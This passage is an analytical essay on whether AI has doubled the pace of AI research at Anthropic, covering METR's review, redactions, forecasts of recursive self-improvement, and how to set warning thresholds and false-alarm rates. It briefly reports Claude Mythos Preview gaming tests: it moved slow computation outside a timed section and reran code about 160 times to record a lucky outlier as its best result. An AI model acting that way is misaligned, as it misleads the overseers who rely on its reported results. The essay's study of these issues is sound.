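Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can check the index's arithmetic but have to take the 80 per cent figure largely on trust. Seeing the removed evidence might not settle the question either, since METR says much of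 it had several plausible interpretations.

METR's independence affects how far to trust its judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in, and that METR accepts no payment for such work but uses AI companies' models for free. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. These facts are reasons for caution, but they do not indicate whether the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

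Anthropic's private view was close to METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report of August 2026 said the effect of AI on its research was "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

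### A jump, a steeper trend, or both

Anthropic's September scores suggested that Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which progress returned to roughly its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are consistent with this explanation, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. The estimated rate of progress rose from about 1.7 times the old rate, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9 times with the unreleased models included.

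A jump and a steeper trend could both have occurred. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the discussion site LessWrong redrew METR's graph in several ways. One version, with a jump at Mythos Preview and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted the points well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the model, raised the figure to 1.69. Both figures are below METR's 1.9 because the jump accounts for part of the rise.

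The distinction between a jump and a steeper slope affects both the forecast and the likely cause. The steeper slope after the jump might be evidence that AI was improving AI research, since it began around the time that Anthropic's staff gained a much stronger assistant. The jump would not be evidence of this if it came from an unusually large model. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The error bars on the scores are wide enough that this pattern could be noise.

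Some of the researchers interviewed named causes other than AI. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another favoured a different non-AI cause, whose name Anthropic had redacted. If Anthropic began hiring faster in 2025, some of the recent gain would come from those recruits, and a survey of how helpful staff found AI would not reveal it.

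### What a doubling would imply

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, drew the most dramatic conclusion from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that AI has doubled overall progress and works out how much AI must be helping researchers for that to be true.

1. Overall progress combines better software with more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
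2. Better software comes from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as effective.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers need still more help to maintain it, perhaps ten times as much as they would get without AI.

The last step follows from the growth model, in which a steady pace requires effort to grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. When software improves twice as fast, this difficulty also grows twice as fast, so effort must too. Anthropic can't double its hiring rate indefinitely, so AI would have to provide an ever larger share of the effort.

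Cotra notes that staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, close to her estimate of ten. This is only moderately reassuring, since METR had already found that people answer such questions poorly. The match also depends on the allowance for harder ideas. Without it, a twelvefold gain would make software progress 3.5 times as fast under her square-root rule, and overall progress about 2.6 times as fast if software accounts for two-thirds of the total. In deriving her tenfold figure, Cotra also assumed that AI caused the doubling, so the figure isn't separate evidence that it did.

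She then considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with better AI speeding up researchers further so that they build better AI sooner. What she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time, but Anthropic redacted the details.

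One year of doubled progress can't confirm that AI will keep speeding up its own development. A one-off improvement in tools would produce the same doubling, but its effect would then fade, whereas compounding requires each new generation of AI to raise the pace again. Training compute has also kept growing, so AI may have become a better researcher partly because of new hardware. To tell whether software alone could keep raising the pace, an analyst would have to observe several successive increases and subtract the effect of that hardware.

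Forecasters still had reason to revise their views. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, although its lowest alternative figures are not.

### Looking beyond the benchmarks

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that an index of this kind can measure only tasks with checkable answers, which are the tasks developers train models to do. Models could therefore improve quickly at programming and mathematics while making little progress at choosing which questions to study. He adds that METR did not say which tests went into the index, so outsiders can't judge how narrow they were.

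Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents took on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. The agents had no access to the papers, and the original researchers graded their work. The agents managed much of the engineering but responded poorly to feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. Salvaggio compares AI systems left to improve themselves to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, which amplifies the same sound until only noise remains.

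The experiment is good evidence that AI cannot yet do research by itself. It does not conflict with METR's estimate, which is about people working with AI, because a researcher can choose the question and let an agent write the code. His point about benchmarks limits METR's finding more seriously, and METR itself restricted its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

Counting discoveries would avoid some of the problems with benchmarks, because outsiders can check public records of discoveries and developers can't train a model on a discovery that nobody has made yet. According to METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined such records in August 2026, from computer security, mathematics and algorithms, to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery.

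A rise in discoveries would not prove that AI is helping to make them. If more people look for security flaws because AI has made the search fashionable, they will find more flaws even if AI doesn't help them. AI could also be helping even if the rate of discovery stays steady, because the remaining problems may be harder. Analysts would learn more by recording who or what made each contribution. METR has tried this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, by sorting the improvements according to whether people or AI agents made them.

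### What companies could record

Most of the uncertainty about Anthropic concerns information that AI companies already have or could easily collect. Chan and colleagues propose measures to track how far AI has automated AI research and what effect this has. Several would help separate AI's contribution to the speed-up from other causes.

| Measure | How it would help to find the cause |
|---|---|
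| Number of researchers | Shows whether faster hiring could explain a speed-up |
| How the company divides its compute | Shows whether experiments or training runs received more |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff | Should rise if computers take over work from people |
| How researchers spend their time | Shows which tasks people have handed over to AI |
| Experiments that compare people and AI on research tasks | Measure AI's ability under controlled conditions |
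| Staff surveys | Cover work that is hard to count, but depend on people's judgement |

No single measure is enough to establish that AI is causing its own speed-up. The capital share, for instance, would also rise if chips became more expensive. But if spending on compute and the number of researchers both grew at their old rates while people handed more work to AI and the pace of progress doubled, AI would be the most likely explanation. The case would be much weaker if hiring had doubled at the same time.

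Other measures relate to human oversight, such as how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what permissions it has, and how often it tries to subvert its instructions. These matter because a company could speed up its research by checking less of what AI produces. Chan and colleagues warn that a rise in both high-stakes use and defects in AI-generated work would be a serious concern, even if each looked tolerable alone.

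Companies have commercial reasons to keep such figures private, as Anthropic's redactions showed. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Meanwhile, outside groups could estimate headcount and compute from public sources. The records would be most useful if companies began keeping them before the pace of progress next changes, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards how long a researcher would have taken without AI.

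## Choosing warning signs and setting alarm levels

Records like these are useful as warnings of a cascade only if someone has decided in advance which readings call for action and who will act. Choosing those readings is difficult because nobody has a set of past AI cascades to test an alarm on. Companies have set some alarms anyway, and one went off in November 2026.

### Which capabilities need an alarm

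In late 2023, AI companies began to publish promises about what they would do if their models became dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls these if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain protections in place or delay the model. He calls the capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published detailed frameworks of this kind, but none had explained how it chose its tripwires.

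Karnofsky proposed five criteria. There should be a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm. The protections should be hard to put in place, since a company can adopt easy ones straight away. The possible damage should be very large, which for Karnofsky meant a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The capability should be described precisely enough to design a test for it. Finally, it should have some chance of arriving fairly soon. Skill at fraud would probably fail the damage criterion, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents.

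Karnofsky made a tripwire testable by pairing it with a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Developers can then design tests that are easier to run and that measure skills a model would need to pass the limit eval. A model that fails one of these easier tests probably lacks the dangerous capability.

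One of his six tripwires was the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. He left out the ability to do research in other fields, partly because the AI research tripwire could serve as an early warning for it. That choice assumes something like a cascade, in which skill at AI research comes first and skill at other research follows.

A tripwire marks the point at which protections must already work, so a company also needs an earlier warning sign. Companies have only partly adopted this idea. Anthropic intends its threshold for AI research to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast, and it now publishes regular risk reports that METR has reviewed. But a threshold based on how fast progress already is can give little warning of a speed-up.

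### Ranking signs by how much they would change a forecast

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a method for finding useful warning signs. The institute asked AI experts and skilled forecasters which earlier events would most change their view of a distant risk, and arranged the answers in conditional trees. Each branch shows how likely an event is and what the forecast of the risk would become if the event did or did not happen. On average, questions from the trees were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

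Suppose a forecaster gives a cascade a 10 per cent chance and can watch for one of two signs.

| Sign | Chance that it appears | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it does not | Average change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent passes a hard research test | 25% | 28% | 4% | 9 points |
| An agent designs a much better successor alone | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 1.6 points |

The first sign is more useful because either result would change the forecast. The second would be far more dramatic, but it will almost certainly not appear, and its absence would barely change the forecast. If the agent passes the test for the first sign, the forecaster can add a branch to the tree for whichever further event would then matter most.

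Forecasters can also use conditional questions to estimate what would follow a warning sign. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study of what might happen if AI progress became three times as fast. METR chose broad indicators, such as an unprecedented rise in the world's energy consumption and a higher risk of a disaster on the scale of COVID. The answers to such questions help decide how strongly to respond to an alarm. They are still judgements, and if the people who build a question tree share a mistaken assumption, they will rank the signs wrongly.

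### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a cascade has a 10 per cent chance of starting in a given year, and an alarm catches 80 per cent of cascades. Out of 100 such years, ten would have a cascade, and the alarm would sound in eight of them. With a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, it would also sound in 18 of the other 90 years. Eight of the 26 alarms would be correct, so an alarm would raise the estimated chance of a cascade from 10 to 31 per cent. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, it would raise the estimate to 82 per cent.

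The general rule uses odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of cascades caught / false-alarm rate)

Before an alarm sounds, the odds of a cascade are 1 to 9. The first alarm multiplies those odds by 4 and the second by 40. Cutting false alarms usually helps more than catching the few cascades an alarm still misses. An alarm that caught every cascade but kept the first alarm's 20 per cent false-alarm rate would raise the chance of a cascade only to 36 per cent.

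The starting chance also matters. If it were 1 per cent instead of 10, the chance would be only 29 per cent even after the better alarm went off. Nobody knows the right starting chance for AI, or either rate for any alarm used on frontier systems, so an evaluator should try several values for each.

Evaluators also need to specify the period a false-alarm rate covers, because a low rate per check can become a much higher rate over a year. If an evaluator checks a sign every month and each check has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 22 per cent, assuming the checks are independent.

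Adding a second warning sign can help a great deal or hardly at all. In the table below, each sign catches 80 per cent of cascades and has a 20 per cent false-alarm rate.

| Rule | Cascades caught | False-alarm rate | Chance of a cascade after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Two independent signs, both needed | 64% | 4% | 64% |
| Two independent signs, either enough | 96% | 36% | 23% |
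| Two closely correlated signs, both needed | 76% | 16% | 35% |

Independent signs make mistakes for different reasons. In the last row, the second sign repeats 80 per cent of the first one's false alarms, so agreement between them adds little evidence of a cascade. Two capability indexes would probably behave like this, because they share many benchmarks and both would rise if developers trained harder on programming. A capability index and a record of how researchers spend their time are more likely to be wrong for different reasons. Even when two signs are independent, requiring both makes the alarm miss 36 per cent of cascades instead of 20.

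The right alarm level depends on what the response costs. If a response costs C each time and would prevent a loss of B in a real cascade, it is worthwhile when the chance of a cascade is above C/B. Extra testing that costs a fiftieth of the loss is worthwhile above 2 per cent, while a long pause that costs half the loss is worthwhile only above 50 per cent. A company could therefore start extra tests when one sign appears and pause only when two independent signs agree.

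### Leaving time to respond

A correct alarm is no use if it comes too late. Suppose a company tests once a month, takes two weeks to check a surprising result, a month to agree on what to do, and six months to improve its security. Up to eight and a half months may pass between the first sign and the finished response.

An alarm that comes a year ahead leaves this company three and a half months to spare. But if AI progress doubles in speed, the same progress takes six months, and the response finishes two and a half months too late. Lead times from a slower period therefore need correcting, especially if the alarm is meant to detect faster progress. The company could set a lower alarm level, though this would cause more false alarms. It could also do most of the security work in advance. If only one month of that work remained, the whole response would take three and a half months.

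Outsiders have less time to respond because companies use new models before announcing them. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely available to its staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. The model could help with research during those weeks, so the internal release date matters more than the announcement date for detecting a feedback loop. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before the internal release, which it had not done for earlier models.

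### Tests that stopped giving evidence

Many companies' early alarms depended on rule-out tests. Anthropic, for example, tested its models on research tasks that it thought a model would need to be able to do before it could speed up AI research much. As long as the models failed, the company had good evidence that they were not close to the threshold. Anthropic reported these scores in April, along with the score it considered equivalent to a certain number of hours of human work.

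| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Equivalent human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a small program for an AI chip | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times | 200 times: 8 hours; 300 times: 40 hours |
| Forecasting a data series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3: 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 17 times | 34 times | 52 times | Above 4 times: 4 to 8 hours |
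| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | Above 12: 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90%: 40 hours |

Mythos Preview passed every four-hour and eight-hour mark, and two of the three 40-hour marks. Anthropic concluded that the set no longer provided evidence that a model fell short of the threshold, and did not use the results in its decision. But the results did not show the model had crossed the threshold either. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous capability. If every model with the capability would pass a test, and so would 95 per cent of models without it, passing raises the chance to only 10.5 per cent.

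A failure is good evidence only if the test gives the model a fair chance. On the chip task, Opus 4.6 fell short of the eight-hour mark with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. With an experimental scaffold, it achieved a 427-fold speedup, well beyond the 40-hour mark. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited how much text some models could use at once. Scores can also be too high. Mythos Preview sometimes cheated, once by moving the slow part of a calculation outside the timed section, and Anthropic threw out those scores.

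Karnofsky warned in 2024 that easy tests would eventually provide neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger, so he wanted companies to design limit evals before they needed them. When its tests saturated, Anthropic relied more on its capability index, a staff survey and the judgement of the executive in charge of its safety policy. If overall progress on the index has not sped up, AI is probably not speeding it up, although a slowdown in hiring or compute could hide AI's effect.

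### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

As of April 2026, a model could cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in two ways. It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could dramatically accelerate AI progress through automation, which Anthropic described as roughly "compressing two years of AI R&D progress into one".

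Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic also listed mistakes that a good researcher would avoid. In one case, the model reran the same code in about 160 more experiments to get a lucky measurement, then recorded an outlier as its new best result. When staff claimed the model had made a major research contribution alone, the company checked and found each contribution smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind.

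These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a researcher, but they are weaker evidence about acceleration, which does not depend on replacing anyone. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation, and asked for more leading indicators. Anthropic considered this possibility in its April document but thought it unlikely. It expected a doubling to require either very broad abilities or extreme specialised ones that staff would notice.

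Anthropic revised the threshold in July. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definitions are more detailed. In Cotra's paraphrase, the new threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

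The new wording makes an alarm easier to trigger in some ways, because Anthropic can now act on its expectations and AI only has to be a plausible cause. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. On a strict reading, that would fall short of the April threshold but could meet the July one.

Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline makes the threshold harder to reach, since a slow period can't exaggerate the increase. A fixed baseline also prevents the standard from rising along with progress. If the company compared each year only with the year before, a pace that grew by half every year would never count as a doubling, even though after four years it would be about five times the original.

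Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes to its policy. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and it still called the risk from automated research low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found this judgement noticeably less confident than before and noted that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. The *Risk Report* also covered an internal model, Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appeared stronger than Mythos, and Anthropic did not plan to release it. Outsiders who followed only public models would therefore have missed it.

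According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", because the figure in the private version of the report was only just below two. The events that followed all took place within nine days in November.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Anthropic states in a revised stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
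| 5 November | METR publishes its reviews |
| 6 November | Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says that this model has not met it |
| 10 November | Anthropic states in a second revised filing that it has met it |

In the first filing, Anthropic also said it had not found any current model to be over the threshold. It said it had no plans to let Claude design and build future frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*.

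METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold by then. These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

Cotra went further and read METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled, with AI probably the main cause, as meeting both conditions. Her reading is reasonable, but it depends on a number very close to the threshold, and METR's estimates from the index fall on both sides of it. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a period of relatively slow progress before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The increase might therefore be smaller when measured against the policy's baseline, the fastest sustained earlier rate, than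 it was in METR's comparison.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, though they look contradictory, because the system card assessed one model, while the filing relied on the overall rate of progress and what the company expected from future models. Even so, Anthropic described the card's assessment as uncertain.

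The dispute shows how hard it is to run an alarm whose threshold is within the measurement error. By the time the best estimate passes 2, the true value may have been above 2 for some time. If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, its announcement came almost four months later. At twice the old pace, those months would have brought nearly as much progress as eight months did before. A company that wanted more warning could act once it thought there was, for example, a 20 per cent chance that the pace had doubled. It would respond to some false alarms, but that is acceptable if the first response takes little time or money.

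Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. An alarm set at 1.5 times would have drawn attention to the acceleration before November, although nobody could have been sure then that it would continue.

### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels, as Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* explains. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reached High for self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical meant fully automated AI research, shown either by a research agent better than any person or by progress equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a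 row.

Google DeepMind has separate levels for automation and acceleration. Its 2025 framework gave twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example of acceleration that would reach the level. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at about 30 per cent.

A threefold speed-up in progress from AI would probably exceed the Anthropic and Google DeepMind levels but not the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI required for Critical. OpenAI's High level could be reached much earlier, since it depends on how much AI helps researchers and doesn't require a measured change in pace. The companies also use different baselines, so we can't conclude from Google DeepMind's answer that its research has sped up less than Anthropic's.

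All three companies set these thresholds to detect AI that speeds up AI research. A cascade that made laboratory work, financial fraud and surveillance reachable without helping AI researchers would not set off any of them. Other thresholds might catch parts of it, but each covers a separate danger.

### Signs worth watching

Some of the most widely reported signs are hard to turn into alarms. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software. That share can rise by at most another 20 points, however much further AI research speeds up. METR's time horizon is imprecise for long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR gives no precise estimates beyond that length. A sudden doubling of the time horizon above 16 hours could therefore go unnoticed.

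The lead times below are rough judgements, except where the table gives a measured figure.

| Sign | What it would show | Likely lead time | Who can measure it | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass on a hard rule-out test | The model may no longer lack a prerequisite | Months, if the test is well matched to the danger | Developers and outside testers | Models pass it long before they have the dangerous capability |
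| Arrival of a prerequisite shared by many capabilities | Several new capabilities may be within reach | From days to months | Anyone who can test the model and has a dependency map | A wrong arrow or an overlooked route |
| Internal precursor during training | The model has formed a part that it needs | About 15 per cent of the time to arrival in one small model; unknown at the frontier | Developers | The model uses the part for something else |
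| Slower recovery from small disturbances | Critical slowing down near a tipping point | Unknown for new AI capabilities | Developers and operators of agents | Many sudden changes give no such sign |
| Longer time horizon | Agents can complete longer tasks | Months before they can run whole projects | METR and developers | Too few long tasks |
| Rising slope ratio | Overall progress has sped up | None for the speed-up itself; perhaps months for its effects | Outsiders for public models; developers for all models | One jump looks like a lasting trend |
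| Larger share of code written by AI | Staff have handed over programming | Perhaps months before research speeds up | Developers | It approaches 100 per cent and does not measure progress |
| Staff reports of faster work | AI is helping researchers | Perhaps months | Developers | People misjudge how much time they save |
| Faster progress without faster growth in staff or compute | AI is a likely cause of the speed-up | Little, because progress must speed up first | Developers, or a regulator with access to their records | New ideas from people produce the same pattern |
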